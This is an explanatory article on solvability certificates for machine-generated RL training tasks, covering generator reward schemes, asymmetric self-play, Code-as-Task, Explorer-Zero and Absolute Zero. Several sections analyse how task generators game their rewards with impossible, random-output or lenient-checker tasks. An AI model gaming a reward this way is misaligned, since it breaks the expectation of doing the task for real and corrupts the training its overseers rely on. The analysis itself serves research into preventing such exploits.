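# Solvability certificates: requiring proof that a generated training task can be solved

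## How a task generator earns reward for bad tasks, and what a solvability certificate is

A solvability certificate is evidence that at least one attempt at a machine-generated training task succeeds, and it is required before the task is used. Certificates are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. People write tasks slowly, so researchers have also trained models to generate them. But a model rewarded for generating tasks can earn that reward with tasks that are impossible, ambiguous or pointless. Requiring a certificate is one way to address this.

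### Tasks, generators and solvers

A task has a starting state, an instruction and a checker, which is the program or rule that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In a maze, the starting state is the layout of the walls and the agent's position, the instruction is to reach the goal, and the checker tests whether the agent got there. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses programming puzzles. In one type, the starting state is a Python program with an input, the instruction is to give the output, and the checker compares the model's answer with what the program returns. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger tasks, in which the starting state is a whole software repository with a bug in it, the instruction is a set of tests that the repaired code must pass, and the checker runs the tests.

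The model that creates the tasks is the generator, and the model that trains on them is the solver. (Papers also call them proposer and solver, challenger and reasoner, or teacher and student.) They can be two separate networks or, as in *Absolute Zero*, one network under two different prompts. In notation close to that of *CompassPlay* (2026), a round of training goes like this. The generator produces a task with checker $c$. The solver makes $k$ attempts $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and the checker gives each a 1 or a 0. The average is the solve rate,

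$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c(y_j).$$

The solver's update uses the individual ones and zeros, while the generator's uses another number, usually a function of $s$. The round then repeats with both models slightly changed. This loop is attractive because the tasks can get harder as the solver improves, without anyone writing harder ones. Whether they get harder in a useful way depends heavily on which function of $s$ the designers pick.

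### Three ways to pay a generator

The oldest of the three choices here is minimax: pay the generator the negative of the solver's return, where the return is the total reward that the solver collects. With pass-or-fail tasks this comes to

$$r = -s.$$

A minimax generator is rewarded for producing tasks on which the solver does badly. The aim is robustness, since a solver that copes with the worst tasks should cope with the rest. But the solver also does badly on tasks that nobody can do. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a minimax generator therefore has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals.

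*Absolute Zero* has a reward that cuts off both extremes:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1.\end{cases}$$

The generator now earns the most when the solver succeeds, but only rarely. Wei and colleagues use a similar but harsher scale. A bug that fails their validity checks earns $-1$, a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes earns $-0.8$, and a valid bug that it sometimes fixes earns $1 - 1.8s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate.

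Other designers put the peak in the middle, at $s = 0.5$. One such reward, among the options in *ANCORA* (2026), is

$$r = 4s(1-s),$$

which is 1 when the solver passes half the time and 0 at both ends. Up to the factor of four this is the quantity $s(1-s)$ that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses under the name "learnability" to select training environments. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, pay along a bell curve with its top at the same place. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward a generator for tasks near the edge of the solver's ability, and *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) restates their formula as $1 - 2|p - \tfrac12|$. The $p$ in it is slightly different from a solve rate, though: it measures how often the solver gives its own most common answer, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as a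 confident right one.

Learnability rewards are rewards for generating tasks that the solver sometimes passes and sometimes fails. They include the $1-s$ rule and the mid-peaked rewards.

### Four kinds of bad task

A task can be bad because it is impossible, meaning that no attempt passes its checker. The walled-in maze goal is the standard case.

A generated task can also be ill-posed, meaning that its instruction, checker and correct outcomes do not agree, or that nothing determines the correct outcome. A Python program whose output depends on the order of a set may print something different on each run, so "predict the output" has no right answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed the rule that decides which tasks enter training, which they call the gate, and found that such programs filled the training pool and training collapsed. A task can also be underdetermined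 in a subtler way, without randomness. One type of *Absolute Zero* puzzle asks the solver to write a program that fits some example inputs and outputs. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, so Zhao and colleagues have the generator attach a message describing the intended one.

A wrongly checked task has a clear instruction and a correct outcome, but its checker accepts something else. Such tasks are strictly speaking ill-posed as well, but they do a different sort of damage. The checker can easily be wrong when the generator writes the answer key. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) observes that there is no inherent reason to trust the generator's solution over the solver's, since in most self-play set-ups both start as the same pretrained model.

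Finally, degenerate tasks are solvable and may be checked correctly, but they earn the generator reward while teaching the solver little. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that over long runs of theorem proving, the generator collapses to artificially complex problems that do not help the solver improve. Wei and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. If a solver finds long multiplication hard, the generator can set nothing else throughout training, lengthening the numbers to stay at the difficulty that earns the most reward.

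### Eight attempts at an impossible task and at a random one

Suppose that the solver makes eight attempts at every task. The table gives what the generator earns for different numbers of passes.

| Passes out of 8 | Minimax, $-s$ | $1-s$, with 0 at the extremes | $4s(1-s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.875 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |
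| 8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

An impossible task is always in the top row. Under minimax it earns zero, the most any task can earn, so it is optimal. Under $1-s$ it also earns zero, but solvable tasks can earn more, so training on that reward doesn't encourage the generator to produce impossible ones.

Now take a program that prints one of eight values at random, with a checker that runs the program afresh for each attempt and compares the result with the solver's prediction. Whichever of the eight values the solver names, it is right with probability 1/8. The single most likely result is one pass in eight, which happens 39% of the time and pays 0.875, the highest figure in that column. There is some risk for the generator, because about 34% of the time no attempt passes and it earns nothing. For a task that the solver passes with probability $p$, the average payment over many draws works out as

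$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8,$$

which at $p = 1/8$ is about 0.53.

The generator can earn even more with a program that chooses at random among four values instead of eight. The expression peaks at $p \approx 0.26$, with a value of 0.65, and this program is almost exactly at the peak. (Wei and colleagues, whose reward for valid bugs is a rescaled version of this one, give the best target as around 0.2.) Moving the peak to the middle, as $4s(1-s)$ does, doesn't help. A program that prints the result of a coin flip then earns 0.875 on average, which is the highest average any task can earn with eight attempts.

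A rule that gives no reward at $s = 0$ removes the incentive to set impossible tasks but still rewards ill-posed ones highly. In one respect it favours them, because the reward for a well-posed hard task falls as the solver masters it, while the reward for asking the solver to predict random output never falls, since no amount of training improves the prediction. Wei and colleagues describe the same exploit for software bugs. A generator that may write the tests can include one that passes at random with the probability that earns the most reward, which gives it the maximum expected reward whatever the solver does.

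### What bad tasks do to the solver

The harm on the solver's side depends on how the update works. A common method for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same task. In the simple version that Liu and colleagues use, an attempt with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. (Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of attempts with a negative one. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. The task produces no update at all.

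An impossible task under GRPO is therefore mostly a waste of computation. The waste can be large, since the solver has to generate all eight attempts in full before anyone learns that they were useless. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models, throws out every group in which all attempts passed or all failed and samples more until the batch is full, which keeps the updates informative but pays for the discarded attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out the cost of persisting with one task until it has yielded both a success and a failure. The expected number of attempts is

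$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1,$$

or about 10 when the solver passes a tenth of the time and about 100 when it passes a hundredth. As $p$ goes to zero the number grows without limit, so on an impossible task the sampling never stops unless someone caps it.

*Absolute Zero*, by contrast, computes its average reward over all tasks of the same type, so eight failed attempts at one impossible puzzle score below average and the update makes those attempts less likely. This is worse than no update, though probably not by much, because the solver had no successful answer it could have given instead.

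A wrong answer key can teach the solver to make mistakes. Suppose the key gives 12 when the correct answer is 14, and seven attempts give 14 while one gives 12. The mean reward is 0.125, so the wrong attempt has an advantage of +0.875, each correct attempt has −0.125, and the update makes the wrong answer more likely. If the generator makes the same mistake across many tasks, the effect accumulates. With random output, a lucky guess also has an advantage of +0.875, but a different guess is rewarded each time, so the updates should largely cancel out and leave noise.

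This difference matters for judging any remedy, because impossible tasks are the easiest bad tasks to define and exclude but also do the solver the least direct harm.

### What a certificate is

Write a task as $T = (z, x, c)$, with starting state $z$, instruction $x$ and checker $c$. A solvability certificate for $T$ is a witness $w$, an attempt made from $z$, for which

$$c(w) = 1.$$

A gate that requires certificates admits a task only if its witness passes the checker or was obtained in a way that guarantees it would pass. The gate is separate from the generator's reward, which applies to tasks already in the pool, and a system can have either without the other.

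Witnesses come in three forms. The first is a reference solution, which is code or a sequence of actions that comes with the task and that the gate runs against the checker. Wei and colleagues get theirs with almost no extra work. Their generator starts from working software and breaks it, and the validity checks confirm that the tests pass on the original version, so restoring that version solves the task.

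A demonstration is a recording of some agent reaching the goal. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the generator acts in a simulated environment first and describes the task afterwards. The checker compares the solver's final state with the generator's. Since the generator reached its final state from the same starting state the solver gets, the task must be possible.

The third form is a verified answer, which a program such as an interpreter or a proof checker produces or confirms. *Absolute Zero* runs each proposed program on its input and takes the output as the answer. A system can also combine forms. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the generator writes an optimization problem together with code to solve it, and established solver software independently computes the true optimum. The generator gets no reward if the software cannot solve the problem to optimality,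 and a reduced reward if the formulation is sound but the generator's code is incorrect. The system therefore requires a verified answer but only encourages a correct reference solution.

A valid certificate proves that some accepted attempt exists, or $\exists y : c(y) = 1$. A solve rate above zero proves the same thing, because any attempt that passed is such a $y$. The certificate adds information when the solver fails every time. After eight failures, the designers can't tell whether the task is impossible or the solver would pass it once in twenty tries, since a task of the second kind also produces eight failures about 66% of the time. With a certificate, they can keep the task and let the solver try again when it is stronger.

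The instruction $x$ does not appear in the condition $c(w) = 1$, so a task can have a valid witness and an instruction that no reader could follow. *Explorer-Zero* therefore adds a filter that rejects a task if its description names an application or object that never occurred in the generator's run. The condition also assumes that the checker is correct, so 12 is a valid witness in the example with the faulty answer key. The random program can pass too, because a generator that submits one of the eight values as its witness succeeds one time in eight and can resubmit. To guard against this, *Absolute Zero* adds a determinism test that runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

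A witness can also exist without the solver being able to find it. For example, a generator can multiply two large primes and set the task of factoring the product. Checking the certificate takes one multiplication, but the solver may never find the factors.

A witness also doesn't show whether the task is worth learning. *CompassPlay* notes that checkers in general can confirm a solution without establishing how much training on the task would help. The optimization system therefore multiplies its validity and correctness terms by a third term, which scores how informative the problem's structure is likely to be for the solver. Performance fell when its designers replaced that graded reward with a plain pass or fail.

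## The case for demanding a solution with every task

A generator that has to do a task before setting it cannot set an impossible one. This is the oldest argument for solvability certificates, and its main attraction is that it holds however the generator is rewarded. Even under the minimax rule, a generator that must first walk to the goal never sets a maze whose goal is walled off, so a designer can safely reward it for every failure of the solver. The generator's solution is also useful once the task enters training, as a lesson for the solver or as the checker itself, and much of the evidence for requiring solutions concerns these uses.

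### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, gave one agent two policies, a generator called Alice and a solver called Bob. Alice acts from a starting state $s_0$, ends up in some state $s_t$, and takes a stop action that hands control to Bob. In the repeat game, the environment resets to $s_0$ and Bob has to reach $s_t$. In the reverse game, Bob has to get from $s_t$ back to $s_0$ without a reset. The target state serves as the instruction, so neither game needs a written one. The checker tests whether Bob's state matches the target, within a margin if states are continuous.

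The rewards depend on time:

$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps that Alice and Bob take and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The two share a limit of $t_{\max}$ steps, and if Bob runs out of time, $t_B$ counts as $t_{\max} - t_A$. A task that Bob fails therefore pays Alice $\gamma \max(0,\, t_{\max} - 2t_A)$. In the paper's maze experiments $t_{\max}$ was 80 and $\gamma$ was 0.1, so a failed task that took Alice 10 steps paid 6, one that took 30 steps paid 2, and one that took 40 or more paid nothing. Alice does best with the shortest task that Bob can't do. Sukhbaatar and colleagues wanted this, since such a task should lie only just beyond what Bob can already manage.

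They also argue that Bob must know a quickest route between any two states that a route connects, once neither player can do better by changing policy alone. The argument assumes a simple world with finitely many states, no randomness in its transitions, and policies stored as tables. Alice must then be earning zero, because a positive reward would mean that Bob takes longer than Alice did on some task, and Bob could improve by switching to a quickest route. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never sets, Alice could set it by following a quickest route, finish in fewer steps than Bob, and earn a positive reward, which contradicts the first step. Alice's demonstration matters to this proof because Alice can earn a reward only by finding a faster route, which Bob could also take.

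The paper acknowledges that the guarantee no longer holds with neural networks and small gradient updates. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, Alice settled on a preferred direction, and Bob mostly learned to swim that way.

In the experiments Bob alternated between self-play and a separate target task, and self-play generally reduced the number of target-task episodes he needed (the paper doesn't count the self-play episodes). The most informative comparison for certificates is with an Alice that acts at random, because she also does every task before setting it, so her tasks are as well certified as a trained Alice's. In a corridor of 25 states, the random Alice gave Bob some help at first but then held training back, because random walks seldom go far and Bob never saw a long trip. In a maze with a key, a light and a door, the trained Alice moved from tasks involving one object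 to tasks involving two and then three, while the random Alice never got past one. Proof of solvability keeps out impossible tasks, but in these experiments a useful curriculum also required a generator that was rewarded when Bob had difficulty.

### Why the reverse game needs a reversible environment

A certificate, as defined earlier, is an attempt made from the task's own starting state. In the repeat game, Alice's trajectory fits this definition because she and Bob both start at $s_0$, and Bob could in principle copy her actions. If chance affects the outcome, the copy might fail, and the trajectory then shows only that the goal is reachable with some luck. In the reverse game, Bob starts at $s_t$, where Alice stopped, and has to get back to $s_0$. Alice's route from $s_0$ to $s_t$ implies that a return route exists only if some action undoes each of her moves.

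Suppose Alice can drop a ball into a pit from which nothing can retrieve it. Bob then fails every time, and Alice's reward is $\gamma(t_{\max} - 2t_A)$, which is close to the maximum for any task if she drops the ball early in her turn. This is the minimax incentive again, and Alice's demonstration does nothing to stop it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues restrict their method to environments that are reversible or nearly so, or that can reset. In an appendix, they describe a milder version of the problem, in which one return trip takes much longer than the outward trip and Alice's best policy may be to set that task repeatedly.

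Undoing a task can also be easier than doing it. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth to gain the momentum to climb out of a valley, but rolling back down takes little skill. A reverse game would give Bob the easy task of rolling down, so the paper uses only the repeat game there.

Where the environment is reversible, though, the reverse game may well teach more. In the maze's target task, the light is off and the agent must turn it on. When the light was initially off in only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse game helped and the repeat game did poorly, because in the reverse game Bob typically had to turn the light back on. A game that certifies its tasks therefore doesn't necessarily train the right skill.

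### A robot arm that sets its own goals

OpenAI's robotics team applied the repeat game on a much larger scale. In *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), they trained a simulated robot arm to rearrange objects on a table.

1. The simulator places objects at random, and Alice and Bob each get their own copy of the scene.
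2. Alice moves the arm for a fixed number of steps, 100 in the experiments with blocks. Wherever the objects are at the end becomes Bob's goal.
3. A program checks that at least one object has moved and that none has fallen off the table. If either test fails, the goal is invalid and the episode ends.
4. Bob, starting from the original scene, tries to put every object within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians of its place in the goal.
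5. Alice collects a reward, and the game continues until Alice has set five goals or an invalid one. After Bob's first failure, Bob sits out the remaining goals.

Alice gets 1 for a valid goal, a further 5 if Bob fails, and a penalty of 3 if any object ends up outside the placement area, which is the space that the arm can reach and the camera can see. The totals are:

| Alice's goal | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
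|---|---|---|
| Valid, inside the placement area | 6 | 1 |
| Valid, with an object outside it | 3 | −2 |
| Invalid | 0, with no turn for Bob | 0, with no turn for Bob |

Apart from adjustments for validity and placement, this is a pure minimax scheme, so without a demonstration it would reward impossible goals, such as a block floating in mid-air with no gripper near it. Plappert and colleagues replaced the 2017 time-based rewards with this simpler scheme and saw no loss in performance.

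The other large change is in what happens after a failure. A solver that fails a hard goal gets almost no information from a sparse reward, as the earlier arithmetic about eight failed attempts showed. But Alice's trajectory contains a complete set of actions that reaches the goal. When Bob fails, the system labels that trajectory with the goal that it reached and trains Bob to imitate it, adding an imitation loss to the ordinary one:

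$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{imitation}}.$$

Clipping the imitation term stops a single demonstration from changing the policy too much. The system discards Alice's demonstrations of goals that Bob reached alone, because Alice may have reached them by accident and by a clumsy route.

The results, all in simulation, were strong for their time. Bob learned four tasks that played no part in its training: pushing, flipping, picking up and stacking one or two blocks. For comparison, Plappert and colleagues trained policies directly on a mixture of the four tasks, with and without hand-designed curricula. The policy without a curriculum made no progress. A curriculum that gradually moved the goals further away produced a policy that could push and flip a single block, but even the fullest set of curricula never produced one that could pick up or stack. A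 larger version of Bob, trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes, could set a table, arrange chess pieces and assemble simple puzzles with objects not seen in training. It had more trouble with rolling balls, rainbows built from curved pieces, and towers of more than three blocks.

The team then switched off the imitation and kept everything else, and Bob completely failed every test task. Each goal in that run still came with Alice's demonstration, so it was still provably achievable, but that guarantee made no visible difference to Bob. The ablation is good evidence that a demonstration is valuable as teaching material, but much weaker evidence for requiring proof that a task can be solved. The paper has no run in which Alice proposes goals without first reaching them, which a direct test of that requirement would need.

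### What the extra rules were for

Requiring a generator to do each task first does not ensure that its tasks are useful, which is why the robot arm also needed steps like the validity check. Each of the extra rules deals with a goal that Alice can demonstrate. If nothing has moved, Bob achieves the goal by doing nothing. If an object is on the floor, usually because Alice knocked it off the table, landing it in the same spot at the same angle is mostly luck. An object that rolls out of the camera's view creates a similar but less severe problem, because the goal is physically possible but hard for reasons that have little to do with skill at moving things.

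These are degenerate tasks in the sense used earlier. Each of Bob's failures on the floor goal would have earned Alice 5 points, and Alice could knock objects off tables repeatedly. The paper doesn't report whether Alice did this before the rules existed, and none of its ablations removes the rules, so they are evidence that the designers expected the problem or encountered it in development, but not of how bad it would have been.

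The penalty for leaving the placement area is also smaller than it looks. An out-of-area goal that Bob fails pays 3, while an ordinary goal that Bob solves pays 1. If Bob fails ordinary goals with probability $f$, Alice's average payment for one is $1 + 5f$. An out-of-area goal that Bob always fails then pays more whenever

$$3 > 1 + 5f, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f < 0.4.$$

So once Bob solves more than 60% of the ordinary goals, Alice gets more reward by pushing something out of sight, unless Alice can find a harder ordinary goal. Alice did find harder goals in the two-block setting, where later versions of Alice beat Bob more often than earlier versions did. These goals included several blocks lifted together and a tower steadied by a joint of the arm. This may be why the gap in the penalty didn't matter much in practice.

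*Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, a 2024 paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision, later applied the same idea to traffic. It trains a teacher to generate driving scenarios that the teacher can solve and the student can't. Requiring the teacher to solve each scenario is important in driving because an adversary that controls the other cars can easily cause a crash that no driver could avoid. The requirement also makes the method similar to designs with an antagonist, a second solver whose success earns the generator a reward but isn't required for a task to be used.

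### Code-as-Task

A target state is a poor way to describe most of what people want from a language model. A customer who asks to return a skateboard doesn't care about the exact final contents of the shop's database, and the agent has only the text of the request to work from. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine, Sukhbaatar and two colleagues (2025) therefore had the generator write the solution, the instruction and the checker as separate items, a format they call Code-as-Task.

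The generator is a language model that first explores an environment through its tools, for example by looking up a customer's orders. It then submits four things:

- an instruction in ordinary language
- a checker, written as a Python function
- an example solution
- three failure cases, which are attempts that the checker ought to reject.

In one of the paper's examples, the instruction includes a customer's name and email address and a request to return a skateboard and send the refund to a particular PayPal account. The checker looks up the order and tests whether the return has the right item number and payment method. For a task about changing a flight, a failure case might involve canceling the booking or charging the wrong card.

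A program resets the environment and runs all of it. The task enters training only if the code runs, the example solution passes the checker and all three failure cases fail it. Otherwise the generator gets the error message and can revise. In the terms used earlier, the example solution is the reference solution and shows that $c(w) = 1$ for some $w$. The failure cases add evidence that $c$ sometimes returns 0, which a solvability certificate does not provide.

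Zhou and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as both generator and solver. They generated 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts, 15 per task, and then trained the solver to imitate its own successful attempts. They mainly compared their method with Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE), an earlier method in which the model writes only instructions, without exploring first, and then judges its own attempts. The table gives the percentage of existing test tasks that the model completed on a single try.

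| Environment | Before training | PAE | Code-as-Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation with tools | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web browsing | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Online shop | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Airline | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

Code-as-Task nearly doubled the average, from 12.0% to 23.5%, while PAE barely changed it. But the certificate can't be credited with the whole gain, because the two methods differ in three ways. Code-as-Task explores the environment before writing tasks, supplies solutions and failure cases, and scores attempts with a program, and PAE does none of these. Web browsing also accounts for about three fifths of the average gain, and the paper's prompt for web browsing asks for an instruction and an expected answer, with no example solution or failure cases. The generator had found the answer by browsing to it, which is a kind of demonstration,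 but the full four-part format seems to have had little to do with the largest improvement.

A second experiment helps to separate the causes. Zhou and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, attempt the tasks, and trained the small model on all of its attempts, whether they passed or not, so the checker's results had no influence on training. Code-as-Task then beat PAE by only 2.1 points on average (32.2% against 30.1%), compared with 10.6 points when the small model learned from its own successes. Exploration and better instructions were available in both settings, so the difference suggests that most of the benefit came from scoring attempts reliably. The comparison is not entirely clean, however, because the teacher also changed.

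### What each filter removed

The paper's most useful evidence on certificates comes from adding the filters one at a time in the online shop. When the only requirement was a checker whose code ran, 47.7% of the generated tasks got through. That fell to 9.5% when the generator also had to supply a solution that passed, and to 5.2% when the failure cases were added.

One of the researchers then read through attempts at the admitted tasks and sorted them by whether the reward was right. A false negative, in their usage, is an attempt that scored 0 because the task was impossible or badly specified. A false positive is one that scored 1 without doing what the instruction asked. (The main text puts the sample at 50 attempts per variant and an appendix puts it at 200.)

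PAE's tasks produced many false negatives, and adding a checker on its own hardly helped. The checker was often impossible to satisfy, for instance because it looked up an order that didn't exist. Requiring a working solution cut false negatives substantially, as advocates of certificates would predict, but it also increased false positives. One admitted task asked for the exchange of a steel water bottle for a glass one, but its checker tested only whether the order's status had changed to "modified", so exchanging any other item would also have passed.

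This is a selection effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a weak generator writes 100 tasks, 90 with strict checkers and 10 with lenient ones. Its solutions are often wrong, so they pass a strict checker one time in ten and a lenient one nine times in ten. The filter admits nine tasks of each kind, which raises the share of lenient checkers from 10% to 50%. A passing solution is stronger evidence of a lenient checker when the generator is less competent.

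The failure cases are meant to catch checkers that are too lenient. A checker that accepts any modified order will probably accept at least one of three deliberately wrong modifications, and the task is then dropped. In the hand-labelled sample, the failure cases removed all false positives. If the sample was 50, though, that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The same model also writes the checker, the solution and the failure cases, so the same error could affect all three. Even so, the failure cases clearly reduce false positives.

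A large share of false negatives survived every filter. The typical cause was an instruction that left something out, such as "Help me return one of my latest orders", which doesn't specify the order. The example solution still passes because it was generated with a particular order in place. The designers may have caused some of these omissions, because they delete order numbers from the shop's instructions after generation to stop the solver from using them before it has logged in to the customer's account.

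The remaining errors were false negatives, which do less harm than false positives under this training method. The solver learns only from attempts that scored 1, so a false negative wastes an attempt, while a false positive teaches the wrong behaviour. This helps explain how performance nearly doubled even though so many tasks in the pool were unfair. The unfair tasks still did some harm. In the calculation environment, Zhou and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 800 Code-as-Task problems and another on 800 problems that they had developed from hand-written examples and inspected for quality. The copy trained on the inspected problems did better, although those problems came with no solution from the generator, only an answer on which a quarter to a half of the model's 16 attempts agreed.

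### Explorer-Zero

Most of the trouble just described arises because a model writes the checker in Code-as-Task. *Explorer-Zero* returns to the repeat game, in which nobody writes a checker, but tries to keep the written instruction. Its environments are a text-based household (ALFWorld), a text-based science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and simulated apps for activities such as shopping, music and payments (AppWorld).

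The generator looks around, declares a task it might do, and does it, marking subtasks as complete as it goes if it chooses. The system saves the generator's final state to check the solver against, and the solver sees only the written description. That description is written last, so it can follow what the generator actually did. In effect, the generator builds the task backward from its solution.

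The comparison covers only what has changed since the start, because requiring an exact match would be too strict. In the household and the laboratory, it matches objects by type, so moving one apple counts the same as moving another. In AppWorld, it covers only applications that the description mentions and that changed during the generator's run. If a subtask only looks something up, and so changes nothing, the solver must make the same query and get the same value.

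The remaining problem is matching the task description to the trajectory, where Code-as-Task was weakest. *Explorer-Zero* applies three rules before a task reaches the solver: the generator must have submitted a final description, no two subtasks may be redundant, and the description must pass the filter on names mentioned earlier. Two subtasks are redundant if their state changes are identical and their descriptions share more than 60% of their distinct words. The generator gets no reward for a proposal that breaks the rules. The share of proposals that passed rose from roughly 45% early in training to around 80% later, so the generator learned to satisfy them.

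The filter on names catches a description that mentions something the generator never touched, but not one that omits something the generator did. Suppose the generator creates a playlist and deletes an old one, but describes only the creation. The description passes the filter because it mentions the music app, where both changes were made, but a solver that follows it exactly would fail to match the generator's result. One of the paper's own examples has a related fault, which the rules allow. The generator marked a subtask as creating a playlist and adding relevant songs before it had added any, so the saved state for that subtask is an empty playlist.

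*Explorer-Zero* also uses the saved states as a counterpart to imitating Alice. A solver that fails the whole task receives a reward equal to the fraction of subtasks whose saved states it reached at some point, so eight failed attempts can still earn different rewards and produce an update. In AppWorld, about 22% of attempts earned zero reward by the end of training, compared with 39% in a version without subtasks.

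The method in *Explorer-Zero* outperformed the researchers' own runs of the Self-Challenging method in every environment. It completed 85.1% of household tasks compared with 66.4%, 42.9% of laboratory tasks compared with 35.7%, and, with a 30-billion-parameter model, 59.7% of AppWorld tasks compared with 51.9%. Reinforcement learning on AppWorld's human-written tasks reached 62.7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using saved states instead of written checkers, because *Explorer-Zero* also trains its generator alongside the solver, while the Self-Challenging generator stays fixed.

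Of the evidence here, one ablation comes closest to testing whether the generator should do the task first. In one version, the generator wrote tasks from a description of the environment without acting in it, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts served as the target. In another, the generator acted first, without subtasks. The version in the last column also acted first, but with subtasks.

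| Environment | Written without acting | Done first | Done first, with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 59.3 | 65.7 | 84.3 |
| Laboratory | 4.8 | 24.7 | 42.9 |
| Apps (30B model) | 29.5 | 45.8 | 59.7 |

Doing the task first raised scores by about 20 points in the laboratory and 16 in AppWorld. The household gain of 6 points is smaller than the first column's standard deviation of 9.4, so it could be noise. In the laboratory, the model trained on tasks that nobody had done scored slightly below the untrained model's 7.0%. These results support requiring a demonstration, but acting first also gives the generator information about what the environment contains and replaces a majority vote with a state that an agent reached. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from excluding impossible tasks.

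Like the repeat game from 2017, saving and comparing states requires a simulator that can be reset, and the live web can't be reset.

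## The case for admitting only tasks whose answers have been computed

Unlike the live web, a Python program starts afresh every time it runs. If the task is to predict what a program returns, running the program supplies the answer. Some researchers therefore skip the generator's demonstration and admit a task only after an interpreter has computed its answer. Pu and colleagues argue that this check matters more than the reward for either the generator or the solver. They argue that a strict check can make up for a poor generator reward, and even for a solver reward that never uses the correct answers.

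### Puzzles that an interpreter can check

An early version of the idea, in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022), used no reinforcement learning. Language models wrote programming puzzles, each a Python function $f$ that returns True or False. A solution is a second function $g$ whose output makes $f$ return True. In one example, $f$ tests whether a number plus 50,000 equals 174,653, and $g$ returns 174,653 minus 50,000. The code of $f$ is both the checker and the only instruction, so the two can't conflict as they often did in Code-as-Task.

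The model reads a sample of human-written puzzles and continues the list with new ones. A filter removes duplicates, code that doesn't parse, and puzzles that can be solved with a simple guess, such as a whole number from −10 to 100. The model then makes 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and the interpreter runs each attempt for up to one second. Up to eight correct solutions per puzzle go into the training set, and puzzles that no attempt solves are discarded. Each surviving puzzle therefore has a reference solution, although the model finds it after writing the puzzle.

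Haluptzok and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, to imitate a million puzzle-solution pairs from various sources. They tested it on 228 human-written puzzles, with 100 attempts at each. Codex, in the last two rows, was a much stronger model from OpenAI.

| Source of the training pairs | Checked by the interpreter | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 7.5% |
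| GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters | Yes | 15.4% |
| GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters (itself) | Yes | 20.6% |
| Codex | No | 21.5% |
| Codex | Yes | 38.2% |

Checking the Codex pairs raised the result by almost 17 points, even though the unchecked set contained more text. The model also learned nearly as much from its own checked output as from Codex's unchecked output.

However, the filter removes both puzzles that have no solution and wrong solutions to solvable puzzles. A model that learns by imitation copies wrong solutions, so those alone could account for most of the gap. Training on the unchecked pairs also nearly tripled the score, so unchecked data doesn't necessarily ruin a model that trains on it once. The collapses described below happened in a loop, where each round of training affects the tasks in the next.

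### How *Absolute Zero* admits a task

Zhao and colleagues put the interpreter inside such a loop. Their tasks all come from a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing.

| Task type | The generator writes | The solver sees | An attempt passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The program and the input | It equals the computed output |
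| Abduction | A program and an input | The program and the output | The program turns it into the same output |
| Induction | Inputs and a message for an existing program | Half of the input-output pairs, and the message | It is a program that reproduces the outputs, including the hidden ones |

For deduction and abduction, admission works like this:

1. The interpreter runs the program on the input. The program must finish without an error and return something.
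2. A filter rejects any program that uses a module on a forbidden list.
3. The program runs again on the same input and must return the same value.
4. The system stores that value as $o$, which completes the task.

An induction task reuses a program that has already passed, and every new input must produce a valid output. The system does not check the message, although it is the closest thing the task has to a written instruction. An admitted task joins the pool regardless of the reward the generator earned for it.

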